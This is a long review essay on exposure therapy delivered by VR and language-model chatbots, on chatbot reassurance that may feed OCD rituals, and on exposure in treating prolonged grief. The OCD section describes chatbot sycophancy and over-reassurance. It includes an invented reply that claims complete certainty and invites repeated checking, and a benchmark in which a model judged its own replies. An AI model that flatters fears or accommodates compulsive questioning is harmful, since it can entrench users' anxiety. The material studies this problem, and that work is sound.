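| Comparison | Usual care (in effect, no treatment) | Usual care | No treatment |
| Effect after treatment (d) | 2.0 | 0.18 on avoidance, 0.26 on distress | 1.34 |
| Serious adverse events | None | 12 with the program, 8 without; none of the 12 judged related to it | None |
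| Average time in the headset | 124 minutes | 145 minutes | 153 minutes |
| Average total session time | Not reported | 392 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Person in the room | Graduate psychologist, for the headset and basic safety | Mental health worker, who also explained the therapy and set homework | Psychologist or assistant, who also reinforced the therapy's principles |

"Automated" is therefore slightly misleading. In the heights trial, the psychologist seems to have done little beyond helping with the equipment, and that trial had the largest effect, which is good evidence that a script can deliver most of the treatment for a simple phobia. But the gameChange patients who had their full course of sessions spent only 37% of the time in the headset and the other four hours or so with a member of staff. Some of these staff had never delivered therapy before and all had only half a day's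 training, so the program did greatly reduce the expertise the health service needed. Freeman and colleagues presume that the human contact was important and acknowledge that their trial can't separate its effect from that of the VR.

### Language models that plan exposures

A scripted program can treat only the fears its designers thought of, because they have to write every scene in advance. A language model can produce a new scene for each user. If a woman is afraid of asking her landlord to fix the boiler, the model can play the landlord.

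*VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) describes a system of this kind for social anxiety, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One chatbot acts as the therapist. It asks what the user fears and why, then plans six days of practice, with two scenes each at low, medium and high difficulty. Other chatbots, with animated faces and voices, play the people in the scenes. An easy task might be ordering food from a waiter of the opposite sex, and one of the hardest is playing truth or dare with two strangers. After each scene, the user reports back to the therapist chatbot, which adjusts the plan.

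Ten people recruited at a university tried it. Their average score on a social anxiety scale fell from 57.9 to 52.2, a statistically significant drop. But the study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer when their anxiety is high often feel somewhat better a week later anyway.

Some of the design choices are more informative than the result. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 36 people with social anxiety, who most often wanted a chatbot to be outgoing and gentle. So the characters use gentle words even when they play someone irritable, and they keep the conversation going when the user falls silent. Users can also rewrite a scene that seems too hard, for instance by turning the waiter into a classmate.

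Each of these features makes practice more bearable, which some people may need in order to start at all. But the features also resemble the biscuits that the man with the dog phobia carries. Someone who fears awkward silences can't learn that she would survive one if the software always fills them. One participant was grateful for the therapist chatbot's advice to view strangers as robots. The advice may well have been calming, but a human exposure therapist would probably treat it as a safety behaviour.

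*Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower use of a language model, which is to write scripts for imaginal exposure. In this exercise, the patient imagines a feared situation in detail, often by listening repeatedly to a recorded script, and many people find it hard to write one. Users of the chatbot, ImaginalExpoBot, pick one of eight situations, such as a party or a job interview. The chatbot then asks about the setting, the sounds and smells, the other people and the user's own thoughts, usually over 10 to 15 exchanges. It turns the answers into a short story in the second person and reads it aloud. The researchers describe no progression from easier to harder scripts, so users set the difficulty themselves by choosing a situation and deciding how much to tell the chatbot.

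Five therapists reviewed the tool, and 19 people aged 18 to 23 used it over two weeks, completing 88 exercises in total. Several users said it helped them prepare for real events, such as meeting a new roommate. One complained that it "just regurgitated what I said to it". Wang and colleagues report that the scripts kept anxiety within a "window of tolerance", high enough to be useful and low enough to bear. This claim rests on the impressions of therapists and users, since the team did not report ratings of fear during the exercises. Staying within that window is also easier for people who are not very anxious to begin with. The researchers excluded anyone with severe symptoms, and participants scored an average of 20.3 on a questionnaire where 20 or less counts as no social anxiety.

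The therapists who helped design ImaginalExpoBot advised that its scripts should stick to everyday details and avoid catastrophic outcomes. This caution is sensible for a tool that people use alone. But some people with social anxiety fear the catastrophe itself, and a script about a pleasant, slightly crowded living room may never expose them to it.

### Can a language model write the hierarchy?

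The most careful study of how a language model grades exposure tasks by difficulty involved no patients. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to write hierarchies for people preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others can barely see or can't see. Few clinicians know how to treat this disorder with exposure and response prevention (ERP), so a tool that drafts the plan could be useful.

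It is also a hard test. Most people with OCD recognise that their fears are exaggerated, but about 70% of people with body dysmorphic disorder have limited or no insight, and around a third are completely convinced that their perceived flaw is real. To a woman who is certain that her skin is repulsive, going out without make-up may seem like a pointless humiliation rather than a test of her belief. Suicidal thoughts are also common in the disorder, especially in people without insight.

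The researchers wrote 72 descriptions of imaginary patients, covering every combination of three body areas (hair, skin and nose), three levels of insight (good, limited and absent), two levels of detail, two ages (15 and 40) and two genders. They gave GPT-5 each description once and asked for a hierarchy of ten exposures in order of difficulty, without providing examples. Two specialists also wrote hierarchies for 18 of the descriptions, nine each, and a third specialist reviewed them. Three other experienced psychologists rated all 90 hierarchies from 1 to 5, believing that trainees had written them.

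| Average rating (1–5) | GPT-5 (72 lists) | Specialists (18 lists) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Specificity | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| Range of difficulty | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Safety | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| Overall quality | 4.66 | 4.61 |

Only the difference in range of difficulty was statistically significant. The researchers then told the psychologists that some lists came from an AI and showed them 18 matched pairs. The psychologists identified the AI's list in 17 of 54 attempts, which is worse than guessing. One psychologist got 17 of 18 wrong, which explains most of this result, but none did significantly better than chance. In an earlier study of GPT-4's lists for OCD by some of the same researchers, raters identified the AI's lists 67 to 94% of the time and preferred the specialists' versions.

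Patients' insight made the clearest difference to the ratings. GPT-5's lists for patients without insight scored about 0.25 points lower on safety than its lists for patients with good insight. The gap for the specialists' lists was almost the same, at 0.22 points. Planning exposure for someone with a delusional belief therefore appears to be hard for both GPT-5 and the specialists.

Jonathan and colleagues nevertheless think the specialists judged difficulty better, because of raters' optional comments. Fourteen comments said a list was too hard for the patient, and 13 of those were about GPT-5's lists. One list, for a 15-year-old with no insight, included going to a large social event without make-up, in bright light, for at least an hour.

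The comments are weak evidence that GPT-5 is more prone to this error, because there were four times as many lists by GPT-5. If both sources had been equally prone to it, GPT-5 would still have received about 11 of the 14 comments, and it would have received 13 or more about one time in five. The researchers' own test of comments about difficulty, whether too hard or too easy, also found no significant difference between the sources. Still, the example is worrying, and GPT-5 may well be worse at this.

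The rating scale is a bigger problem. At least 95% of the ratings on every question were 4 or 5, and no question asked whether the exposures were set at the right level for the patient, though getting that level right is most of a hierarchy's purpose. A hierarchy is also only a first guess. Jonathan and colleagues point out that clinicians keep adjusting it as they see how a patient reacts, whereas GPT-5 worked from a single paragraph and could not ask questions. They conclude that clinicians could use such lists as drafts, which seems about right.

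### Language models in the therapist's chair

Larger trials of therapy chatbots provide little evidence about exposure therapy. In 2025, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a waiting list or to Therabot, a language model trained to hold therapeutic conversations. The trial did not focus on phobias or OCD, for which exposure is the central treatment. In a 2026 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, students were given a chatbot, and their PTSD symptoms did not improve. This result would count against exposure by chatbot only if the chatbot had guided students through their traumatic memories, as a therapist treating PTSD would. Researchers can't infer from symptoms alone whether users faced what they feared, so they would also need to record the exposures.

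*Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)* (Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, 2026) reviewed 23 journal articles published up to mid-November 2025, one of which put a language model in the role of the therapist. Its developers connected GPT-4 to a human-like figure in virtual reality and tried it with a single patient, under a therapist's close supervision. The patient found it suitable for therapy and would recommend it, but rated it low on empathy and natural speech. The review left out conference papers, where much of this work appears, so there may be more such prototypes. This patient and VChatter's ten users provide very little evidence for judging whether a language model can lead exposure safely.

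### Facing a hostile voice

The automated VR trials recorded almost no harm, but a Danish trial called Challenge is a reason not to assume that a frightening simulation is safe because it isn't real. The trial treated people with schizophrenia who heard voices despite taking medication. The therapist uses VR to represent the voice a patient hears as a three-dimensional avatar (Psychiatric News, 2025). The treatment resembles a more immersive version of an earlier one, AVATAR therapy, in which the therapist speaks as the voice through software that disguises the therapist's own (Alevizopoulos, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2026, *Biosensor-Integrated Virtual Reality for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Psychosis*). The patient answers back and tries to regain some control. The trial's published plan, *The CHALLENGE trial* (2022), calls the Challenge treatment exposure therapy.

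*Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations* (Smith, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 271 patients to seven weekly sessions of this therapy plus two boosters, or to the same amount of extra support without it. After 12 weeks the voices were somewhat less severe in the VR group (d = 0.27), close to the average of 0.24 that Alevizopoulos and colleagues found across trials of similar treatments. At 24 weeks the voices were still less frequent in the VR group, but Psychiatric News reports that the groups no longer differed in overall severity. The therapy had no clear effect on how much distress the voices caused.

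Smith and colleagues describe the therapy as generally well tolerated, but report six serious adverse events that it may have contributed to: five hospital admissions for worsening voices and one episode of self-harm. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, adds that 37% of participants had a temporary worsening of symptoms, and that 30% of the VR group spent time on a psychiatric ward during the 12 weeks, compared with 22% of the other group. The difference in admissions could be due to chance in a trial of this size, and people this ill are often admitted anyway. But five admissions among 140 patients for the symptom that the therapy provokes are hard to dismiss when the benefit is small and partly fades.

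The gameChange patients also had psychosis, and the trial's safety monitor judged none of their serious adverse events to be related to treatment. The content of the exposure may matter more than the headset, since gameChange patients practised buying coffee while Challenge patients confronted a persecutor. The two trials may also have differed in how readily adverse events were attributed to the therapy. Trained clinicians led the Challenge sessions, and some patients still got worse. Christensen, Rydborg and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis*, studied the experiences of Challenge patients and therapists. They recommend closer monitoring of anxiety and of how the voices react, and warn that the work may demand more of therapists than ordinary services can sustain.

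### What a person supplies during exposure

A therapist running an exposure in VR watches a copy of what the patient sees, listens to the patient and sometimes reads a heart monitor. According to Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, the therapist looks for signs such as avoidance, physical arousal and dissociation, in which a person feels cut off from what is happening.

Software can already do some of this. In the studies that Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws review, programs judged people's fear from signals such as brain activity and pulse. One system for fear of heights was right 58% of the time, and another from the same group 86%. A third, which used blood flow to tell anxious people from calm ones, reached 96%, but with only 20 participants. Researchers have yet to show that most of these systems work on people whose data wasn't used to build them. Still, detecting panic looks like a problem engineers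 could solve.

Avoidance is harder to detect because a patient can do it invisibly. The needle program registers when users pull their virtual arm away from the nurse, but not when they recite song lyrics in their heads until the injection is over. A therapist can't see this either, but she can notice that the patient seems oddly calm and ask how he is managing it. In the needle trial, fear ratings in the third session ranged from 0 to 10. A 0 may come from an adolescent who has got over the fear or from one who has found a way not to pay attention, and the two need opposite next steps.

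Someone also has to decide whether to continue the exposure. Anxious therapists sometimes ease off when a patient is distressed, which a scripted coach won't do. In the heights program, though, users decide when to repeat a task and when to move up a floor, and the two people who found it too difficult left. A good therapist might have found them an intermediate step, and a language model could in principle invent one on the spot. But it could also make the scene easier whenever a user is unhappy, repeating the anxious therapist's mistake.

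Finally, a person can handle a crisis, and researchers have so far not left that to software alone. The gameChange team excluded people with active plans for suicide. The needle program keeps users seated in case they faint, with a staff member beside them. Wang and colleagues had licensed therapists on call. These precautions were proper, but they mean that the good safety record can't be credited to the software alone. Oxford VR designed the heights program for use without a therapist, and the gameChange researchers suggest leaving headsets in patients' homes, with regular staff reviews. Before anyone relies on such programs at home with no one to call, a trial should randomly assign people to the same program with and without a person in the room, which none of the three automated VR trials did.

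## When does a chatbot's reassurance keep anxiety going?

Most people who take a fear to a chatbot want to hear whether the fear is justified, not to go through exposure, and the chatbot will answer at any hour. For people with OCD, asking can itself be one of the rituals that exposure and response prevention (ERP) trains them to give up.

### The loop

A woman with OCD touches the door handle of a public toilet and thinks of HIV. She half knows the thought is absurd, but she can't bear the doubt, so she asks her husband whether she could have caught it. He says no. She feels better for twenty minutes, then wonders whether he remembered the cut on her thumb, and asks again. Clinicians call this reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a feared thing isn't true.

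Her husband's answer is accurate and kind, but it can keep the fear going. The relief rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask next time. She also never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer, which makes his reassurance a safety behaviour, like the biscuits that the man with the dog phobia carries. A better answer wouldn't help much, because she wants certainty rather than information, and every answer leaves her something to doubt, such as whether she described the handle properly.

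Reassurance from normal test results can also be temporary. According to *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual indicator*, patients' anxiety falls right after an endoscopy that finds nothing wrong, but often returns within weeks if their symptoms continue without an explanation. This is especially likely in people who tolerate uncertainty poorly.

There is less evidence that reassurance itself makes people more anxious. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, patients whose doctors volunteered more reassurance were more likely to become more anxious later, but the link was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, surveyed 53 patients with OCD and found that those with worse symptoms took more care over how they sought reassurance. That would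 make sense if asking were a ritual, but a survey can't show whether reassurance made anyone worse.

### Five answers about a door handle

The conversation below is invented, though the question comes from Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*.

This time the woman asks a chatbot whether she could have caught HIV from the handle. It replies that she couldn't, because HIV doesn't survive long outside the body and doesn't spread through touching surfaces. If she didn't know this, the answer is all she needs.

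Ten minutes later she mentions the cut on her thumb, and the chatbot explains that it makes no difference. She then asks whether the handle might have been wet, and then for the exact odds. In her fifth message, she asks whether the chatbot is completely sure. "Yes, completely," it replies. "The cut was tiny, the handle was dry and you washed your hands straight away. You're safe, and you can check with me whenever the worry comes back."

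This fifth answer reaches the right conclusion, but she learns nothing useful from it that she hadn't learned from the first. It responds to every detail of her fear and invites her to come back for more reassurance. It also lists washing her hands among the reasons she is safe, which may make handwashing a second ritual.

A better reply would be: "You've asked about this handle several times in the past hour, and each answer seems to have helped for only a few minutes. I don't think another would help for any longer, so I'm not going to answer this question again. Feeling unsure is horrible, but you can still get on with your evening. What were you doing before the worry started?"

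This reply doesn't withdraw the original information or hint that she might be infected, but it will probably upset her because she still has the doubt. It offers her support, which she may not be used to asking for. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed 20 people about seeking reassurance and seeking support, and those with health anxiety did not report seeking support at all.

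Repetition is a reason for a chatbot to stop answering only when the facts haven't changed. If her fifth message had said that she pricked her finger on a used needle, the chatbot should have told her to get medical help immediately, because the drugs that can prevent HIV infection have to be started within about three days.

### Therapeutic friction

Effective exposure needs some discomfort, delay and uncertainty, which Zaboski and colleagues call "therapeutic friction". This friction comes from the patient's surroundings, whereas response prevention is something the patient does. The woman might be able to bear her doubt but never have to, if she can get an answer the moment she wants one. How much friction remains depends on how quickly the answer comes, how fully it settles her doubt, how closely it fits her particular fear, how hard it is for her to ask, and how often she can ask before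 the other party refuses.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest three routes by which AI could erode this friction:

- **Exaggerated reassurance.** Herring gull chicks peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A chatbot may similarly provide a stronger version of what people with OCD seek from others. A husband hesitates and knows only so much, but a chatbot answers fluently, and the woman can rephrase her question until the answer fits her doubt exactly.
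- **Sycophancy.** A model that goes along with her view of the danger may list unlikely ways of catching HIV from a handle. That would confirm the fear that therapy is meant to disprove.
- **Accommodation.** Clinicians use this word when relatives take part in a patient's rituals, for instance by answering the same question every night. Relatives get tired, refuse, or join in the treatment. Chatbots don't reliably recognise that their answers have become part of the disorder.

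Even a perfectly honest chatbot would be accommodating the ritual of seeking reassurance if it answered the same question forty times, so developers can't solve this problem just by making models less agreeable.

Zaboski and colleagues also set out six predictions and the results that would count against them.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | It returns no sooner |
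| What matters is how fast, certain, specific and repeatable the answers are, not who gives them | These properties make no difference, or chatbots have an extra effect of their own |
| Sycophantic replies during exposure reduce the mismatch between what patients expect and what happens | The type of reply makes no difference |
| Cutting down on AI reassurance helps about as much as cutting down on reassurance from family | Adding it to ERP brings no extra benefit |
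| AI use helps to explain who improves in ERP, beyond how faithfully patients do the exercises | The link disappears once researchers account for the exercises |
| What patients use AI for predicts their results better than how much they use it | The amount of use predicts results at least as well |

Some researchers argue that reassurance from AI may weaken the learning that exposure depends on, but they acknowledge that no study has tested this. They base the argument on the resemblance to family accommodation, which often goes with worse symptoms and a poorer response to treatment. The analogy is reasonable, but patients who are more unwell probably also ask their families more questions, so even the family evidence doesn't establish that accommodation makes symptoms worse.

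The fourth prediction matters most to patients. A trial could confirm the third without showing whether anyone's treatment suffers, because researchers disagree about how much the mismatch between expectation and outcome contributes to recovery.

### What people with OCD describe

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, searched a Reddit forum about OCD for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 posts. In 35, people described obsessions about AI, such as a student's terror of being falsely accused of cheating. In 31, people described using AI for compulsions, such as seeking reassurance, confessing and getting it to make their decisions. The other posts were more general, and many warned people not to use ChatGPT for reassurance.

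Barkhuff reworded the posts to protect people's privacy. One person suspected that their friends thought they were getting better, when they had just started sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT instead. This is worrying because therapists could easily take fewer requests for reassurance at home as a sign of progress. Another person found ChatGPT harder to resist than Google because it addressed the specifics of their fear. But one person wrote that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral, and another that ChatGPT had one day stopped answering their reassurance questions.

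These posts show that some people with OCD use chatbots this way and want to stop. We can't tell from them how common this is, or whether it makes OCD worse, because Barkhuff looked only for posts that mentioned AI, and people with no complaint have less reason to post.

Clinicians report similar cases. In *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Hepburn interviewed the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude about his 2026 perspective article with Ashleigh Golden, which argues that general-purpose chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. Aboujaoude describes a perfectionist patient who used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip. Because a chatbot can always look for a better route or price, he now spends 10 to 12. Aboujaoude also points out that a partner who hears the same question three or four times will stop answering, and that the awkwardness discourages both of them,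 but people don't feel that awkwardness with a chatbot.

Aboujaoude believes that chatbots are also causing anxiety disorders in people who had only mild tendencies before. He may be right, but clinicians are poorly placed to tell, because they don't see the people whose worries went away after one answer.

### How chatbots respond

*Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, presents a benchmark for this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 959 of about 1,900 Reddit posts as reassurance seeking. Three people checked 100 of the posts and mostly agreed with its classifications. Wang then gave 360 of the posts, lightly edited, to four models and had GPT-5.4 judge each reply for eight behaviours, four likely to reinforce the reassurance-seeking loop and four likely to interrupt it.

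| Share of replies showing the behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Likely to reinforce the loop* | | | | |
| Excessive certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Telling users what to think or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeping the discussion going | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Validating the fear or self-blame | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| *Likely to interrupt the loop* | | | | |
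| Admitting uncertainty or limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Helping users judge for themselves | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Naming the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Turning to ways of coping | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

The row on naming the pattern is perhaps the most revealing. Wang drew mainly on posts that the judge had confidently classified as reassurance seeking, and in many of them the writer already had an answer from a doctor or a friend. Even so, no more than 38% of any model's replies named the pattern.

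The figures for excessive certainty are harder to interpret. One 21-year-old, terrified of the nerve disease ALS, wanted reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly replied that it couldn't, but the judge marked the reply as excessively certain. Someone who asks this once should get that answer. Nobody checked the judge's ratings of the replies against human ratings, and the judge was also GPT-5.4, so it rated its own replies.

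That last problem may be large. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their own replies about 0.9 points less concerning, on a ten-point scale, than other models rated them.

Their main results are also more reassuring about OCD than Wang's. They had a language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and other models rated how concerning the replies were. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies. Those with OCD drew the least concerning, except when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with something risky. Overall, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, though more gradually for OCD.

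The two studies don't really conflict. Wang counted even faint traces of a behaviour, while Weilnhammer and colleagues rated its seriousness on a scale that also covered encouraging delusions. One more reassurance about a door handle is mild by that standard. If reassurance does harm, it probably does so over weeks of asking, but Wang tested single replies, and the simulated conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, with no memory of earlier conversations.

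### People who need an answer

Most people who ask a chatbot once whether they can catch HIV from a door handle don't know the answer. Telling them to sit with their uncertainty would be useless and rather insulting. About 2.3% of people in the United States have OCD at some point in their lives, according to figures Barkhuff cites. Even if people with OCD ask far more than their share of anxious questions, a chatbot that treated every worry as a symptom would fail many people who were only worried.

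Reassurance can also last. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a trial in which patients with chest pain either discussed the meaning of a normal result before they were tested, got a pamphlet or got neither. After a normal result, the patients who had the discussion scored 42.0 on a measure of reassurance, compared with 39.2 for the pamphlet and 35.8 for neither, and the difference was still there a month later. So a good explanation can settle a worry in people who haven't already asked many times. Zaboski and colleagues also accept that an environment where nobody ever answers would not be ideal.

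### A quiz during exposure

A chatbot can also relieve anxiety without answering the feared question. Kilic (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy*, describes the treatment of "Lara", a 24-year-old Turkish student with panic disorder and an intense fear of vomiting. In the hardest exposures, techniques such as counting backwards by sevens were often not enough to keep her from avoiding the situation. So from the 24th of her 33 sessions, she talked aloud with ChatGPT for seven minutes at a time during these exposures, asking it to quiz her on general knowledge as a distraction. She spoke English, a second language for her, because it took more concentration. She reported that her anxiety fell within seconds.

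At the one-year follow-up, her score on a questionnaire about fear of vomiting was 9, down from 52 before treatment. She had gone several months without a panic attack and had stayed calm when a friend vomited in front of her. She still used the ChatGPT quizzes about once every two months.

Kilic argues that the quizzes never became a safety behaviour, because they had agreed limits and Lara stayed in the feared situation. This is partly convincing, since the conversations ended after seven minutes however she felt, and she couldn't learn from a question about the planets whether she was about to be sick. But Lara used the quizzes to get away from her anxiety, and she could have credited them with helping her cope. She was using them occasionally a year later, which is consistent with either reading.

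A single case isn't enough to decide between them. Lara had 23 therapy sessions before the first quiz and continued with other techniques alongside it, so she might have done as well, or better, without ChatGPT.

### Telling a question from a ritual

Zaboski and colleagues think the most informative question is how a person knows when to stop asking. Someone with a practical question stops once she has the information, while a ritual continues until the answer feels right. The same applies to therapeutic tasks. A patient might sensibly ask a chatbot to improve her exposure hierarchy once, but revising it until it feels "just right" would be another compulsion.

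In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist advises people with OCD to pause before typing and ask themselves whether the question feels urgent, whether they are trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they are more distressed than curious. If they mostly answer yes, they are probably about to use the chatbot compulsively.

With only the text of one conversation, a chatbot may be able to detect a question repeatedly asked in new words, a demand for complete certainty, or a phrase such as "my doctor said it's fine, but". It can't observe relief, but if it can see message times, it can infer that relief was brief when the user comes back ten minutes later. It may also misjudge someone who asks again because the first answer was unclear.

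A chatbot without memory has almost no way to notice that someone is seeking the same reassurance across conversations. The woman could ask about the handle in five separate chats and each time get an answer that would be good if she were asking for the first time. Memory would help, but it requires storing a record of a person's most shameful fears, and some people in Barkhuff's study were already afraid of who might read their chats. She could also switch to another chatbot or go back to asking her husband, and the first chatbot's memory wouldn't include those conversations.

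Some clinicians suggest that patients tell the chatbot about their OCD. The Sheppard Pratt therapist shares a standing instruction, drafted by ChatGPT, that tells the chatbot to give no reassurance, certainty or probabilities and to steer the user back towards ERP. Zaboski and colleagues see some value in this but warn that models follow such instructions imperfectly and that a distressed patient can open a new session without them. They also warn that checking whether the instruction still works could become a compulsion. This approach can't help people who don't know they have OCD, and Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of cases in the United States are undiagnosed.

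Zaboski and colleagues would rather patients cut down on consulting the chatbot in steps, much as they work through an exposure hierarchy. A patient might first allow herself one question with no follow-ups or rephrasing, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without it. The psychologist Jordan Karr, writing for the International OCD Foundation, has clients set a timer, initially for five minutes, when they feel the urge to ask, and answer the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not".

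Barkhuff also suggests that developers make chatbots stop answering questions that users keep repeating and pause conversations that have gone on for hours. Aboujaoude proposes gentle prompts when an exchange becomes repetitive. Nobody has tested any of this advice as a treatment for AI reassurance seeking. Zaboski and colleagues add that therapists should not restrict a patient's useful AI use, since she gains little if she stops asking about door handles but can no longer write an email.

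## Does facing a loss help the bereaved, and what do AI grief tools do?

People with OCD get better by facing their fears, which is the main reason to worry about a chatbot that keeps reassuring them. Most mourners probably don't have to face their loss in the same way, as a widow does when she tells a counsellor about the night her husband died, although many people assume that every mourner must sooner or later. A minority do seem to benefit a good deal from it.

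### The grief work hypothesis

In 1917, Freud described mourning as slow, painful work in which bereaved people go over their memories and gradually detach themselves from the person who died. Later clinicians turned this into a rule, which researchers call the grief work hypothesis. It holds that people have to confront a loss and "work through" it to recover, and anyone who avoids doing so will suffer later. In *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, Wortman and Boerner describe a survey of specialists in which 65% believed that an absence of grief typically comes from denial or inhibition and is generally bad for people in the long run. About 77% believed that delayed grief occurs.

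Delayed grief is rare. In the studies that Wortman and Boerner review, no more than about 5% of bereaved people coped well at first and became distressed later. One study followed older people from three years before their spouse died until 18 months afterwards. The most common pattern (46%) was little distress at any point. Only 11% became very distressed after the death and then recovered, which is supposed to be the normal course of grief. The people who coped well had not been in worse marriages, and they took a fair amount of comfort from their memories.

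The circumstances of the death make a big difference. In another study, more than 80% of mothers and 60% of fathers were highly distressed four months after losing a child to a violent death.

Working through grief might still help the people who do grieve. Margaret and Wolfgang Stroebe tested this by following 30 widows and 30 widowers for two years. Widows who confronted their loss ended up no less depressed than widows who avoided it. Widowers who confronted it did better, but only by two of the five measures of confrontation. In a later experiment, Margaret Stroebe and others randomly assigned recently widowed people to write about their feelings, their practical problems or both, or not to write. None of the writing groups did better than the group that wrote nothing.

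The psychologist George Bonanno and colleagues found that Americans who spent more time thinking and talking about the dead adjusted worse over the following year or so, as did those who deliberately avoided the subject. People in the most pain may do more of both, so the writing experiment is better evidence, although a few writing exercises are a weak version of what Freud had in mind.

Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed an alternative, the dual-process model, in which bereaved people alternate between attending to the loss and adapting to a changed life, such as by learning to do the taxes a husband always did. Either can become harmful if it goes on too long. A widow who spends an evening trying not to think about her husband will therefore not necessarily suffer for it later.

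### Prolonged grief disorder

A small minority of people remain stuck in grief. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two main diagnostic manuals define this condition. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, requires at least a year to have passed since the death. Nearly every day, the person must long for the one who died or be preoccupied with them. They must also have at least three of eight other symptoms, including disbelief about the death, avoidance of reminders that the person is dead, emotional numbness and a feeling that life is meaningless. The grief must disrupt their life and clearly exceed what people in their culture would expect. The international manual, ICD-11, requires only six months and fewer symptoms.

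In a representative German survey, 4.7% of bereaved people met the American criteria for prolonged grief disorder and 5.4% met the international ones. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, estimates 3 to 4% in representative samples and argues that many higher estimates come from studies of volunteers. Such studies plausibly overstate the rate, because the people most affected by a death have the most reason to volunteer.

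Katherine Shear and colleagues developed a treatment for this condition, then called complicated grief. Shear, Reynolds and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief*, describe a course of 16 sessions. In sessions four to nine, patients revisit the death in their imagination, return to situations they have been avoiding, and work with memories and pictures. In the last six sessions, they have an imagined conversation with the person who died and work on their hopes for the future.

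In the team's first trial, in 2005, 51% of the 49 patients who received this treatment responded to it, compared with 28% of the 46 who received interpersonal psychotherapy, an established treatment for depression. Medical Xpress (2014) reported a larger gap in a later trial with older adults, with response rates of 70.5% and 32%.

The 2016 trial was larger still, with 395 participants. All took either an antidepressant or a placebo and saw a clinician who offered support and encouraged them to resume normal activities. Half also received the grief treatment. Among people taking the placebo, 82.5% were much improved with the grief treatment and 54.8% without it. Thoughts of suicide also became less common with the grief treatment. The antidepressant did not significantly improve grief.

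These results are good evidence that the treatment as a whole works, but they don't establish that revisiting the death is the part that helps. More than half of the people who got only a placebo and some encouragement improved without any exposure.

Bryant, Kenny and colleagues (2017), in *Treating Prolonged Grief Disorder*, report a trial that comes much closer to isolating the effect of exposure. All 80 patients attended ten two-hour group sessions of CBT, which included writing letters to the dead, and four one-hour individual sessions. Half of the patients, chosen at random, used the individual sessions to relive the death. For 40 minutes, they described aloud what they felt, thought and sensed, beginning at the moment they realised that the person was dying and starting again if they finished early. The therapist then discussed the exercise with them for about 15 minutes, and they repeated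 it at home at least once before the next session. The other patients could talk about whatever they liked in their individual sessions.

Six months later, 14.8% of the exposure patients still had the disorder, compared with 37.9% of the others. Those percentages come from only 56 people, but an analysis of symptoms that included all 80 patients also favoured exposure. Two years after treatment, the results still favoured exposure by a wide margin (d = 1.15), though by then the researchers could reach only 41 patients. Reliving the death doesn't seem to have made patients more likely to quit, since five exposure patients and six of the others declined to continue.

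This is the best evidence that the widow could benefit from going through that night in order if she has prolonged grief disorder, but it is not conclusive. The comparison patients had individual sessions with no plan, so some of the advantage may come from having a structured task. The grief scores also don't show whether the patients who cried most were the ones who improved most.

Bonanno's results seem to conflict with those of Bryant and colleagues, because people who dwelt on their loss did worse, including those whose grief was severe at first. But his questionnaire covered thinking about the dead, expressing feelings and searching for meaning in daily life. A widow can do all of that for hours without recalling the moment her husband died. Bryant and colleagues had patients start with the death, focus on it for a fixed time and then stop.

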